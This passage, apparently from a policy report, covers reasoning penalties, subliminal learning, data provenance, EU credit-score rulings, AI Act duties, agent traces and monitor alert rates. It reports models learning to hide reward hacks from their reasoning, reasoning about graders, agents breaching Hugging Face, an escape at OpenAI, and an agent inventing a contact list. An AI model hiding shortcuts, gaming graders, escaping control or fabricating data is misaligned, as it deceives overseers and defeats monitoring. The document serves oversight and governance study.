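By the end of training, a solution whose reasoning mentioned no shortcut was about four times as likely to be a hack as at the start. The reasoning had become worse evidence of whether a solution was a hack because training had rewarded reasoning that looked clean.

This was one small run, and the penalty may not explain all of the change. But in a similar Google run where the grading no longer saw the reasoning, mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) gives the run with the penalty as an example of why Google does not penalise what its models write in their reasoning.

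The same problem can arise with any text that a model learns to write for a reader's approval. Reading a model's reasoning only to check it does not make the reasoning less informative. But once the reader's verdict feeds into the reward, training favours whatever earns a good verdict, and a model can earn one as easily by hiding a shortcut as by avoiding it. Human reading can therefore make later human reading less useful, and a count of readers would not show this. The problem also matters for automated monitors, because many of them rely on written reasoning.

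### Testing the trained model directly

A developer could reply that none of this requires anyone to inspect number lists or grades. Whatever happened in training, the finished model is what affects people, and testers can examine it as much as they like. This strong reply partly supports the weak version of the assumption, because it implies that testers should examine the model people use.

Direct tests work best when testers know what to ask and how to ask it. In one of Nief and colleagues' experiments, a student was trained with a system prompt describing it as ChatGPT. The student named wolves in 97.9% of its answers when the test used the same prompt, but in only 0.9% when the prompt described it as Qwen. A tester who used only the Qwen prompt would have concluded that the student disliked wolves. Egan and colleagues similarly found that students trained on worked reasoning showed little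 of the trait until the test questions also asked for reasoning.

*Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026) found that students often become more likely to express a trait related to the teacher's. For example, if a teacher's favourite colour is emerald, a test that counts only "emerald" could miss a student's shift towards similar colours.

Detecting small shifts in a model's behavior requires a lot of testing. Suppose that training raises the share of answers with some fault from 10% to 10.7%. Testers would need about 30,000 answers from the old model and as many from the new one to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. That much testing is unnecessary for a harmless fault, such as a fondness for otters, but an extra 0.7 percentage points of bad medical advice from a widely used chatbot could affect a great many people.

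Models may also behave differently because they are being tested. Researchers at OpenAI found that reasoning about graders and oversight, which they call "metagaming", increased during training. They warn that a model may stop stating such thoughts legibly in its written reasoning, so testers can't count on finding them there.

Testing during training could catch some of these problems earlier. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026) proposes a way to measure which pressures in reinforcement learning make a trait more common. This would help developers correct a faulty reward before it has shaped the finished model, if they have thought to measure the trait.

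### Recording which model produced which data

When a test reveals an unwanted trait, the developer needs to know where it came from and which other models might have it. OpenAI could search GPT-5.5's training data for goblins because the unwanted habit was the use of particular words. Searching for words won't find a trait hidden in number lists, so the developer can find the affected data only by knowing which model generated it.

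Records also make prevention possible, because a developer needs to know the ancestry of both teacher and student to avoid pairing two that share a starting model. Egan and colleagues' method requires several datasets known to come from one teacher, so it can't be used as designed if someone has merged them with other data and discarded the source labels.

A useful record would therefore identify the model and version that produced each dataset, its starting model, its system prompt and any later filters. For reinforcement learning, it would also include the grader's version and instructions and the separate parts of each score. The record would also cover models that only select data. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects* describes a technique in which a model with a trait chooses among existing examples, and the trait can pass to the student even though that model wrote none of them.

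Such records are easiest to keep for data that a company generates itself. A supplier may not disclose which models it used, and text collected from the web is rarely labeled to show whether a model wrote it.

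## Credit scores and European law on outputs people never see

Someone who is refused a loan may not know that another company's software led to the refusal, just as a developer may not know which model wrote its training data. The European Union's highest court has ruled on this problem in two cases about automated credit assessments. These assessments need not involve a language model, but they work like intermediate outputs because one company's software calculates a score, another company acts on it, and the applicant sees only the result.

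*OQ v Land Hessen*, decided by the Court of Justice of the European Union in 2023, concerns SCHUFA, a private German company that gives lenders information about consumers' creditworthiness. SCHUFA places each person in a group of people with similar characteristics and predicts that the person will behave as the group has. A lender refused a loan to a woman identified as OQ after SCHUFA sent it negative information about her.

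OQ asked SCHUFA what data it held on her and told it to erase entries she believed were wrong. SCHUFA gave her the score and a broad outline of its method. It withheld the individual factors and their weights as trade secrets, and said that its customers made the actual decisions. The data protection commissioner for the state of Hesse rejected OQ's complaint. She appealed to a court in Wiesbaden, which referred the legal question to the Court of Justice.

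### Whether the score is the decision

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people the right not to be subject to decisions based solely on automated processing if those decisions have legal effects or affect them to a similar degree. A company can still make such decisions if they are necessary for a contract, a law with suitable safeguards authorises them, or the person explicitly consents. The dispute was about whether SCHUFA had made a decision at all.

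SCHUFA argued that any harm came from the independent decisions of the companies using its scores, as National Law Review explains. This argument has some merit, because a score affects an applicant only if a lender consults it, and lenders can respond differently to the same score. For example, if an applicant has a 93% predicted chance of repaying a loan, a bank that requires 90% would lend to her, but one that requires 95% would not.

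The Wiesbaden court worried that accepting this argument might leave OQ with a right to an explanation that nobody was both required and able to give. If only the lender had made a decision, SCHUFA would not have to explain the reasoning behind its score. The lender could not explain it either, because it didn't know how SCHUFA had calculated the score.

The Court of Justice agreed, ruling on 7 December 2023 that calculating a score is itself an automated decision if a lender "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to make, keep or end a contract. According to the Wiesbaden court, a low score led banks to refuse consumers' loan applications "in almost all cases". The Court of Justice also warned that companies could get around Article 22 if the law treated scoring as only preparation. Scoring of this kind is therefore unlawful unless an exception applies, and the Wiesbaden court had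 to decide whether German law provided one. Bird & Bird's *CJEU confirms preparatory acts can be automated individual decisions* notes that the duties under Article 22 now fall on the agency as well as the lender.

Verfassungsblog (2023) pointed out that the ruling depends on a factual finding about how banks use the score. The same score could count as a decision when it goes to a bank that nearly always follows it, but not when it goes to a bank that treats it as one of many factors. An agency therefore needs to know how its customers use its scores.

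A high refusal rate among applicants with low scores is not enough to establish that fact. Suppose a bank refuses 98 of 100 such applicants, but would have refused 90 of them anyway because of their incomes. The score then changed the result for only eight. To find out how often the score made the difference, an investigator could compare applicants with similar finances and different scores, or have the bank reassess a sample of applications without the score.

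### What the company must explain

In the second case, a mobile phone company refused a customer, CK, a contract costing €10 a month because an automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet Austria indicated that she could not afford it. When CK asked for an explanation, the agency sent her information that included a score showing very good credit. The Vienna court hearing the case saw clear signs that this information did not match the assessment behind the refusal.

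An expert appointed by the Vienna court thought CK needed her personal data, the mathematical formula, the value she had received for each factor, and the ranges within which different data received the same value. The expert also wanted the agency to disclose other people's scores from the six months before and after hers, so that CK could check whether it had told her the truth.

In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the Court of Justice of the European Union held that CK had a right to a short, understandable explanation of the "procedure and principles actually applied" to her data. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step would be enough, because most people could not use either to contest a decision. But a system's complexity doesn't excuse a company from explaining it. The Court suggested that an agency might tell people how far a change in their data would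 have changed the result.

For example, an agency could tell an applicant that she would have passed if she had lived at her address for three years instead of one. This kind of explanation is harder to produce for a pipeline of language models, because the same input can give different results. The company might have to run the pipeline 20 times with the original facts and 20 times with one fact changed. If the applicant passed in 2 of the original runs and 17 of the others, that fact probably mattered. Asking a model to explain the result afterwards would take much less computation, but the model might give a plausible reason that had nothing to do with the outcome, which would not describe the procedure "actually applied".

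The Court also limited the use of trade secrecy to withhold information. A company that claims a trade secret must show the information to the data protection authority or a court, which then decides how much the person may see. National law can't bar access in every case that involves a trade secret.

### Being affected, reading the output and being able to correct it

The person who reads a chatbot's output is usually also the person it affects. In the credit cases, different parties read the output, are affected by it, and have the power to correct it.

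| Output | Person affected | Who received it | Who could correct it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot reply | Usually the user | The user | The user can disregard it, and the developer can change the model |
| SCHUFA's score | OQ | The lender | SCHUFA |
| Dun & Bradstreet's assessment | CK | The phone company | Dun & Bradstreet |

The lender could have ignored OQ's score and lent to her, but it could not have corrected the score because it didn't know how SCHUFA had calculated it. OQ was best placed to notice a mistake in her data, but she didn't know which data SCHUFA had used.

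More reading by the lender probably would not have helped, because the score alone doesn't show whether the data behind it are right. Showing OQ the score and the data adds only one reader, but it could prevent a wrongful refusal if SCHUFA must then review and correct any errors she finds.

CK's case also shows why it matters which output someone reads. She saw a favourable score, but the phone company had acted on an unfavourable assessment. Anyone who counted her as a reader of Dun & Bradstreet's output would have overestimated how much she knew about the refusal.

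### Rules based on exposure

The two rulings are about influence, since they depend on how a score affects someone. Other European rules apply because people see an output or because a service has many users. The EU's AI Act, which entered into force in August 2024, contains both kinds of rule.

Article 50 of the AI Act is mainly about people's exposure to AI. Providers must ensure that people know when they are interacting directly with an AI system, unless this is obvious. Providers must also mark generated text, images, audio and video so that software can detect them as generated. Anyone who uses AI professionally to make a deepfake must disclose that it is artificial, and a similar duty covers generated text published to inform the public on matters of public interest. These duties make sense where the harm comes from reading or viewing the output, since people may judge a message differently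 if they know a machine wrote it.

Other rules use the number of users as a sign of risk. The Digital Services Act, the EU's main law on online platforms, reserves its strictest duties for platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. Annex XIII of the AI Act includes the number of registered users among its criteria for deciding whether a general-purpose model poses a "systemic risk", and it presumes that a model with at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU has a high impact on the EU market. Other criteria in the annex are unrelated to audience, such as the computing power used in training and the model's capabilities.

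Counting business users is a crude measure, though it captures some indirect influence because a business may use a model on behalf of people who never see its output. A bank that uses a model to assess five million loan applications counts as one business user, while 10,000 small firms that use the same model to tidy up their emails would reach the threshold.

Audience size can also determine who supervises a system. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, amended the AI Act in July 2026. It made the European Commission's AI Office solely responsible for supervising the providers of AI systems built into platforms and search engines that the EU has designated as "very large".

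### Rules based on influence

The AI Act's high-risk rules depend mainly on what a system is for. Annex III lists uses in eight areas, including employment, education, law enforcement and access to essential services such as credit. An AI system that assesses people's creditworthiness is on the list, however many people read its output.

Under the SCHUFA test, whether a score counts as a decision under Article 22 of the GDPR depends on what a lender later does with it. The AI Act instead requires a provider to classify its system before selling it or putting it into use, based on the purpose described in its instructions, advertising and technical documents.

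Article 6(3) exempts systems on the list that do not materially influence the outcome of decisions. A provider can claim this exemption if the system meets at least one of four conditions:

- It performs a narrow procedural task.
- It improves the result of work that a person has already completed.
- It detects patterns in past decisions, or departures from them, and doesn't replace or influence a completed human assessment without proper human review.
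- It prepares material for an assessment.

The exemption never applies to a system that profiles people, meaning that it automatically processes personal data to evaluate aspects of a person such as their performance at work or financial situation.

The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) gives examples of what the exemption covers. It would cover software that sorts school applications by the grade applied for, but not software that labels documents in a visa application "useful" or "less useful", because the labels could change how an official assesses the case. A tool that points an official to the relevant law may count as preparation, but one that recommends a result in a particular case does not.

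Three further duties follow from a high-risk classification. Under Article 14, providers must design the system so that people can oversee it effectively, which includes understanding its limits, resisting automation bias, overriding its output and stopping it. Under Article 26, an organisation that uses an Annex III system to make or help make decisions about people must tell them that it does so. Article 86 lets someone who suffers a seriously adverse decision ask the organisation what part the system played and what the main elements of the decision were. The Article 26 notice resembles the one under Article 50, but it goes to the people a system affects, even if they never interact with it.

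### Guidance on agents and combined systems

In its draft, the European Commission tries to stop companies from avoiding the high-risk rules by splitting one system into several harmless-looking parts. If several AI systems together materially influence a decision about someone, they count as a single system. This includes agents that coordinate through linked actions for a high-risk purpose. A component that would be exempt on its own loses its exemption when it feeds such a decision. A part can stay exempt only if it is genuinely separable and doesn't materially influence the individual case.

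This is the legal equivalent of a system test, but the draft is not entirely consistent. One paragraph treats agents as a single system only if they jointly serve a high-risk purpose. Another seems to deny the exemption to any listed system that is part of an agentic system, even if it has no effect on the decision. Under that wider reading, an agent that only converts scanned applications into text could lose its exemption just because it works with other agents.

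Under the draft, if a provider presents a general-purpose product as suitable for almost anything and does not consistently exclude high-risk uses, the European Commission would treat those uses as intended. Excluding them in the terms of service would not be enough if the advertising promoted them. Hogan Lovells, a law firm, calls this a "very significant expansion" that could bring the providers and users of chatbots and agentic systems under the high-risk rules.

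The draft is not binding, and only the Court of Justice can give an authoritative interpretation. According to the newsletter EU AI Regulation Decoded, the Commission published the draft on 19 May 2026, took comments until 23 July and planned to adopt a final version by the end of the year.

### A hiring pipeline under both tests

Suppose an employer receives 500 applications for a job. One model summarises each application, a second ranks the applicants using the summaries, and a recruiter sees the top ten names. The recruiter interviews some of the ten, and the other 490 people receive a rejection.

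| Rule | What it depends on | Result for this pipeline |
|---|---|---|
| Notice of interaction (Article 50) | Direct contact with an AI system | No notice if applicants only upload documents |
| User thresholds | Size of the audience | One recruiter adds almost nothing |
| High-risk list (Annex III) | Intended use | High-risk |
| Exemption (Article 6(3)) | Influence on the decision, and profiling | Not available |
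| Notice of use (Article 26) | Use in decisions about people | The employer must tell all 500 applicants |
| Explanation (Article 86) | A significant adverse decision | Rejected applicants can probably ask for one |

The exposure tests would identify very little risk here. If the employer added a chatbot to answer applicants' questions about parking, Article 50 would require telling them it was an AI, even though the chatbot had no effect on who got the job. The provider might also have to mark the summaries as machine-generated, but only the ranking model's software would receive the mark, so it wouldn't help applicants.

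The influence tests give a very different result. McCann FitzGerald's *Employment Spotlight* reports that the draft guidelines class tools that score, rank or shortlist candidates as high-risk. The ranking model also evaluates people's likely performance at work, which is profiling, so it can't be exempt. *EU Commission publishes draft guidelines on high-risk AI* (Angene, 2026) adds that a hiring tool may be high-risk even if a person makes the final decision.

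Under the draft, the summarising model and the ranking model would count as one high-risk system. The ranking model receives only the summaries, so leaving out a qualification can decide the outcome for an applicant. The summarising model is harder to classify on its own, because it might seem to perform a narrow procedural task or to prepare material for an assessment.

Some invented numbers show why this matters. Say that the first model leaves an essential qualification out of 2% of summaries, and that anyone affected falls out of the top ten. For each job, the expected number of applicants who wrongly miss the shortlist is

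10 × 0.02 = 0.2

Over 100 jobs, about 20 of the strongest applicants would lose their places on the shortlists. The recruiter would read 1,000 names, but none of those 20 would be among them, so reading the shortlists more carefully would not reveal the problem.

The recruiter could find these errors by comparing some rejected applications with their summaries. If she checked 20 for each of the 100 jobs, she would read 2,000 applications and find about 40 whose summaries left out a qualification. Human oversight under Article 14 would therefore have to include access to the summaries and original applications, as well as the power to put someone back on the list, because a recruiter who can only choose among ten shortlisted names cannot correct an error that excluded another applicant.

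The SCHUFA ruling suggests that a court could treat the same ranking as an automated decision about some applicants but not others. The recruiter reads the ten names on the shortlist and uses the ranking as an aid in deciding about them, but the ranking alone determines the outcome for the other 490 because nobody looks further down the list.

### Nominal human involvement

Critics often say that a company can escape Article 22 by adding a person to the process. If an employee clicks "confirm" on every rejection, the company can argue that it no longer bases its decisions *solely* on automated processing. The applicant then loses the protection even though the results are the same.

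European data protection authorities rejected this argument in guidelines finalised in 2018. Under the guidelines, a token gesture doesn't count as human involvement, and the person must have the authority and competence to change the decision. But an outsider may find it hard to tell a token gesture from a real review, since a high approval rate doesn't show which one took place, as with Claude Code's permission prompts. The SCHUFA ruling makes this distinction less important in some cases, because a score can itself be the automated decision even if a bank employee later signs the refusal. The ruling also gives lenders a reason to understate how much they rely on scores.

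The AI Act leaves less room for this tactic. According to the European Commission, a provider can't avoid the high-risk category merely by requiring human involvement, because that doesn't change what the system is for. Human oversight is already one of the Act's requirements for high-risk systems.

However, human involvement can affect whether an exemption applies. A provider might describe its product as a check on rankings that recruiters have already made, when most recruiters run the software first and then adjust its list. The provider decides for itself whether it qualifies for an exemption, but it must document its reasons and register the system in an EU database. Authorities can later overrule that decision, and can fine a provider that misclassified its system to avoid the rules. They would need to examine how recruiters use the product, because the provider's description would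 not show that recruiters run the software first.

Article 50 has a similar weakness. A publisher does not have to disclose that AI generated a text on a matter of public interest if a person has reviewed it and someone takes editorial responsibility. If an editor only skims the text, readers could lose the warning even though the text is no more accurate.

### When the rules apply

Article 22 of the GDPR already applies, so rejected applicants can rely on the two credit rulings. Most of the AI Act's high-risk duties do not apply yet because the European Union postponed them when technical standards and national authorities were not ready.

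| Rules | Original date | Date after the Digital Omnibus |
|---|---|---|
| High-risk uses in Annex III, including hiring and credit | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk AI in products under EU safety laws | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |
| Marking generated content, for systems already on the market before 2 August 2026 | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2026 |

The rules based on exposure have therefore mostly taken effect first. Providers must already tell people when they are talking to an AI, but employers have another year before they must tell applicants that an AI has ranked them. The Digital Omnibus did not postpone Article 86, which gives people a right to an explanation, but that right covers only high-risk systems. The provisions that define those systems do not apply until December 2027, so applicants may find the right hard to use before then.

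If a provider sold at least one unit of a hiring system before the new date, it can keep selling the same type without meeting the high-risk requirements until it significantly changes the design. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case. How long a pipeline stays exempt could depend on whether replacing one of its models counts as a significant change. The simulations by Ma and colleagues suggest that it sometimes should, since models that did well on one kind of failure often did badly on another.

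### Models used only inside a company

The AI Act covers systems that a company puts into service for its own use, so an employer that builds its own hiring system and keeps it in-house is still subject to the high-risk rules. For general-purpose models, however, a developer's duties generally begin when it places a model on the EU market. The Act's introductory text also excludes models used for purely internal processes, provided that they are not essential to a product or service for others and do not affect people's rights. Research and testing before release are largely outside the Act.

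California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, which took effect in January 2026, partly addresses this. The law applies to models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Its main duties fall on developers with annual revenue above $500 million and can apply before a model has any outside users. These developers must publish how they assess and manage catastrophic risks from using their models internally, including the risk that a model gets around human oversight. They must also send summaries of these assessments to the state's Office of Emergency Services every three months, unless they set another reasonable schedule.

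The agents that broke into Hugging Face included a research prototype that OpenAI never planned to release, so a rule that applied only from release would have missed it. California's law defines a catastrophic risk as one that could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The reported damage at Hugging Face was far below that. A hiring pipeline that wrongly rejects 20 people would not meet the threshold either, whoever used it, although it would be high-risk in Europe. The developers also write the assessments themselves.

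## Logs, traces and monitors for influence between models

A log of what users saw records only how each run ended, and many different sequences of events can lead to the same ending. If a strong applicant misses the shortlist, the employer will learn little about why from the ten names the recruiter saw. The summarising model may have left out a qualification, or the ranking model may have undervalued it, and either mistake could produce the same ten names. Similarly, the invoice pipeline shows "40 invoices processed" whether the first agent miscopied an account number or the third agent garbled it.

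Rerunning the pipeline is less reliable than checking a record of the original run. A model can give different answers to the same input, and the emails, stored data or model version may have changed since then. Even if nothing has changed, an error that occurs in 1% of runs has about a 39% chance of appearing at least once in 50 reruns (1 − 0.99⁵⁰).

### What a useful trace contains

| Field | What it lets an investigator find out |
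|---|---|
| Run identifier | Which records belong to the same run |
| Calling agent and called agent | Where each task came from |
| Exact inputs and outputs | What changed between one step and the next |
| Model version | Which other runs may have the same fault |
| Permissions | Whether the rules allowed the action, and on whose authority |
| Memory read and written | What came from earlier runs |
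| Action and effect | What the software did, as well as what the agent requested |

Published proposals cover different parts of this list. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives a sample record of one agent's request to another, with fields for the workflow, both agents, the calling task, the permissions and the outcome. The record has no field for the exact text or the model version, so it would show that one agent passed work to another but not that an account number changed on the way. *SARC* (2026) recommends logging the rules the software checked, with separate entries for the agent that planned an action and the agent that carried it out. It warns that a log entry such as "the agent decided X" hides whether a person delegated the decision.

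A trace should record the permissions in force when the action ran. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems*, which the Gradient Institute prepared for Australia's AI Safety Institute in August 2026, gives the example of a buyer who mistakenly lets a purchasing agent spend $20,000. The buyer lowers the limit to $10,000 during a negotiation lasting several days, but the agent checked its limit only at the start and agrees to a price above $10,000. The purchase would look legitimate if the log contained only the original limit, and nobody could tell that the agent had relied on an outdated limit if the log contained only the new one.

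A log needs a separate field for the effect of a request, because the request may fail or may not be real. In its study of tool calls, Anthropic could see that Claude had ordered financial trades but not whether any software had executed them.

### Reconstructing a payment to the wrong account

Suppose that in April the invoice pipeline pays $8,400 that it owes a supplier called Harlow into an account ending in 4471, and Harlow complains that the money never arrived. The trace for that run, number 219, contains four steps:

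| Step | Input | Output | Memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| First agent | Invoice for $8,400, "pay our usual account" | "Harlow, $8,400, account 4471" | Read "Harlow: account 4471", saved in run 212 |
| Second agent | The first agent's note | Payment due: $8,400 to 4471 | None |
| Third agent | The payment list | Tool call: pay $8,400 to 4471 | None |
| Banking software | The tool call | Account on file, payment sent | None |

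An investigator can work backwards from the payment. The tool call matches the list and the list matches the note, so the second and third agents copied the number correctly. The invoice contains no account number, so the first agent must have taken it from memory, and the memory entry points to run 212 in March. In that run, the first agent read an email from Harlow asking the firm to pay a lender's account "for this invoice only". It saved the number but left out the condition. A clerk had added the lender's account to the approved list for the March payment, so the April payment passed the authorisation check.

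The firm can now correct the entry, ask the lender for the money and look for other conditions that the same model version dropped.

Without the memory field, the investigator would see no source for the account number and would probably conclude that the first agent had made it up. The firm might then replace the model, but the new model would read the same memory entry and send Harlow's May payment to the lender too.

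The AI Village is a public experiment in which models from several companies share files and a group chat. According to the Gradient Institute's report, OpenAI's o3 invented a list of 93 contacts in mid-2025 and asked Claude Sonnet to look it up. Sonnet created an empty file with the list's name, and other agents took the file as proof that the list existed. Four agents searched for the contacts for four days, even though people repeatedly told them there was no list. A record of who created the file, and from what information, would have made it easier to distinguish from a real contact list.

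### Matching actions to requests

A trace may show what caused each action without showing whose request it served. *Observability for Delegated Execution in Agentic AI Systems* (Mishra and Sharad, 2026) uses "delegation" to mean the authority that a user gives an agent. It proves that ordinary logs cannot, in general, show which delegation an action belonged to.

The proof is that if no field in the log depends on the delegation, assigning an action to a different delegation leaves the log unchanged. With six actions and two delegations, there are 2⁶ = 64 possible assignments, and the log is consistent with all of them. The paper's six-action example doesn't work, but the proof doesn't depend on it. The two assignments contrasted in the example are identical, because all the actions in one trace used Drive and no others did.

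Numbering each session would help, but one request can produce several sessions if an agent retries a step or starts subagents on other systems. Mishra and Sharad therefore propose software that labels every tool call with its delegation as the call runs. The software also records when one agent passes authority to another, so an investigator can find everything that followed from a single request.

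Their system describes actions with a few standard verbs, such as "read" and "share", and doesn't need to inspect prompts or file contents. This protects privacy, but in the Harlow case the record would show only that the agent had read and written memory, not that a condition had disappeared. The record also doesn't reveal intent. If an attacker's email tricks an agent, the resulting actions still appear under the user's delegation.

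### OpenTelemetry's conventions

OpenTelemetry is an open-source project that defines common formats for the records software produces as it runs. Its basic unit is the span, which describes one operation, such as a call to a model, and can link to the operation that started it. OpenTelemetry's *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans* defines fields for the agent's identifier and version, the conversation, the model requested and the model that generated the response. The two models can differ. For example, a request for "gpt-4" may go to the specific version "gpt-4-0613".

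OpenTelemetry's *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans* makes recording instructions, inputs and outputs optional, and advises against doing so by default because they are often large and sensitive. The details and results of tool calls are also optional. A firm that kept these defaults could learn that its third agent had called the payment tool successfully at 9:14, but not which account it had paid. For live systems with a lot of data or sensitive data, OpenTelemetry recommends storing this content separately, under tighter access rules, and putting a reference to it in the span.

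OpenTelemetry's conventions are still in development and had no official release by 21 August 2026, according to the software vendor TrueFoundry (2026). They also don't specify how to determine whose authority an agent is using. OpenTelemetry can carry a delegation label, as Mishra and Sharad acknowledge, but it doesn't define who may issue one or how a subagent inherits it.

### Identifiers for agents

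When an agent acts for a user, the receiving service often logs the action as if the user had taken it. *Identity Management for Agentic AI* (2025) recommends credentials that name both the user and the agent, so the service can record who authorised an action and which agent carried it out.

Researchers have proposed identifiers for AI systems for several years. *Visibility into AI Agents* (2024) suggested attaching an "agent card" with further information about the agent. *IDs for AI Systems* (2024) proposed an identifier for each instance of a system, such as a single chat session, and compared it to the identifier of a particular Boeing 747. Such an identifier is useful in a pipeline that runs ten copies of the same model, because the model's name alone doesn't show which copy made a mistake.

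An identifier could also connect subagents to the agent that created them. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (2025) notes that OAuth tokens, a common kind of login credential, can't do this or link an agent's activity across services. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) says an agent's credentials should be limited in scope, expire, and not be transferable by the agent. Under its guidance, developers would signal major changes to a model, and the organisation using the agent would then have the agent's credentials verified again.

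Identifiers are most useful between organisations that don't know each other. In the Harlow case, they would confirm that the firm's own agents had made the payment with valid permission, which nobody doubted. Identifiers can also create new risks, because attackers could steal one or use a leaked log of identified activity to choose valuable targets.

### Three tiers of governance

The Gradient Institute's report sorts systems of agents into three tiers by the rules their operators share. The tier largely determines how much of a pipeline one trace can cover.

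| Tier | Who governs the agents | What a trace can cover |
|---|---|---|
| Singular | One organisation | The whole pipeline, if the organisation logs it |
| Federated | Several organisations under shared rules | The whole pipeline, if the rules require compatible logs |
| Open | No common authority | Often only one organisation's part |

A firm can leave the singular tier without realising it. If Harlow starts using an agent to answer the firm's emails, the pipeline includes an agent whose records the firm can't see. The companies the institute consulted rarely connected agents deliberately, except in coding, so the two upper tiers partly describe problems that may become common later.

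Even a single organisation with complete logs may not understand what happened. The institute says that every action may be clear while the system as a whole is not, because plans and reasons are spread across many agents. If 12 agents take 50 steps each, a reviewer has 600 entries to read, and there are 12 × 11 = 132 routes by which one agent could directly influence another.

Sometimes no single step was at fault. In the simulated compensation payments described earlier, the problem was the total, so searching the trace for one bad payment would be a mistake.

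The institute suggests fixed formats for handoffs and a map of how information flows between agents. It also suggests measuring how accurately and quickly reviewers can reconstruct completed runs. This would show whether people can use the logs, which the amount of stored data doesn't show. The report offers these measures as options and does not test them.

### Where one company's records stop

A customer's pipeline may send hundreds of requests to Anthropic's public API, and Anthropic can't reliably link them into sessions. It can follow Claude Code sessions from start to finish because it runs that product itself.

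This can hide a harmful plan whose parts look ordinary. A customer might ask in separate requests for a list of a company's payroll staff, a polite email from its IT department, and code for a login page. Together, these could be preparation for stealing passwords. If the customer sends one of the requests to another provider, neither provider has the full set, however well it analyses its own data.

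Customers could attach a run identifier to each request, but an attacker could use a new one every time. Honest customers might also object to letting a provider link all their activity. Anthropic calls for research across the industry on ways to link requests while protecting privacy.

The Gradient Institute recommends that organisations that already work together use shared identities and a common log in which each participant signs the records of its own agents. A signature identifies who vouched for a record but doesn't prove that the record is true.

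### Logging duties under the AI Act

Article 12 of the EU's AI Act requires high-risk systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. The records must help people identify risks and major changes, and monitor how the system works in use. Article 19 requires providers to keep the automatically generated logs they control for at least six months, unless other law, especially data protection law, says otherwise. Article 26 places a similar duty on organisations that use the systems.

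These duties will not apply to hiring or credit systems until 2 December 2027 because they are among the postponed high-risk rules (White & Case, *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*).

Even then, the articles will let the companies decide much of what the trace contains. Article 12 sets out specific contents only for certain biometric identification systems, whose logs must include the times of each use and the input data that led to a match. It doesn't expressly require a hiring pipeline to log the exact text that passes between models. Each company has to keep only the logs it controls, so two companies could both comply and still have no common run identifier for joining their records. The invoice pipeline would probably have no logging duty under these articles, since paying suppliers isn't a use listed in Annex III.

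### What monitors read and where alerts go

Some monitors are simple programs that look for fixed signs, such as a payment to a new account. Others are models that read messages, tool calls and written reasoning and judge whether the sequence looks harmful.

A monitor can detect only what appears in the part of the trace it reads. It may miss a plan spread over twenty tool calls if it reads each call separately, or coordination between runs if it reads each run separately. Agents organised the July 2026 breach of Hugging Face through coordination between runs. Monitoring many runs together can reveal such patterns, but it requires identifiers that link the runs.

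The monitor usually gives each run a score and raises an alert if the score passes a threshold. A second model or a junior analyst may check the alert before it reaches someone who can stop the agent. The Gradient Institute recommends that organisations set a maximum workload for reviewers and track how long alerts wait and how long reviewers spend on each. If there are too many alerts, the organisation should pause less important agents, slow the system down or add reviewers. Reviewers also need the authority to withdraw an agent's access and reverse its actions, since otherwise they are exposed to its outputs but can't act on them.

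The alert about the September escape at OpenAI showed that monitors can work quickly. But one detection doesn't show what share of incidents the monitor misses or how many false alarms staff have to check for each real one. A firm would need both figures from its own traffic to plan staffing.

### Why most alerts about rare events are false

Suppose a company's agents complete 1,000,000 runs a month, of which 10 are seriously harmful. A monitor catches 90% of the harmful runs and wrongly flags 0.1% of the harmless ones:

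real alerts: 10 × 0.9 = 9

false alarms: 999,990 × 0.001 ≈ 1,000

Only 9 of about 1,009 alerts, or 0.9%, are for harmful runs. The monitor correctly classifies 99.9% of harmless runs, but there are so many of them that the remaining 0.1% produce about 1,000 false alerts, far more than the number of harmful runs.

The general formula is

share of alerts that are real = *pc* ÷ (*pc* + (1 − *p*)*f*)

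where *p* is the share of runs that are harmful, *c* is the share of harmful runs that the monitor catches, and *f* is the share of harmless runs that it flags. If a developer tests the same monitor on a set of runs in which half are harmful, 99.9% of its alerts will be real. That result says very little about the number of false alarms in ordinary use.

Catching more of the harmful runs would barely raise the share of alerts that are real. Even if the monitor caught all ten, 99% of alerts would still be false. Reducing the false-alarm rate to 0.01% would leave only 100 false alarms and raise the share of real alerts to about 8%.

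A second check can also help. Suppose another model reviews the original 1,009 alerts, keeps 90% of the real ones and dismisses 98% of the false ones. Staff then receive about eight real alerts and 20 false ones, but the two stages together catch 81% of the harmful runs, down from 90%. The gain would be smaller if both models tended to misjudge the same harmless runs.

A monitor may be worth running even if most of its alerts are false alarms. If each of the 1,009 alerts takes ten minutes to check, checking them all takes about 168 hours, or roughly a month's work for one person. At $60 an hour, this costs about $10,000. If staff can use the nine real alerts to prevent losses of $5,000 each, they save $45,000. But this assumes that reviewers still pay attention after a hundred false alarms in a row. The Gradient Institute suggests planting known failures among the cases they check to measure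 how often they catch them.

### Cost and privacy

Storing exact inputs can be expensive because an agent resends its earlier context at every step. If each of *n* steps adds *k* tokens, a log that saves the full input every time contains

*k* × *n*(*n* + 1) ÷ 2 tokens

If each of 100 steps adds 1,000 tokens to a model's context, saving the full context at every step takes 5.05 million tokens. Saving only the new text takes 100,000, about a fiftieth as much. An investigator can still reconstruct what the model received, provided the log also records each time the software shortens or rewrites the context.

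Keeping only a random sample of runs takes even less storage, but it works better for measuring average speed than for investigating errors. The Harlow error involved two runs, so if the firm kept a random 10% of its traces, the chance of having both would be 0.1 × 0.1, or 1%.

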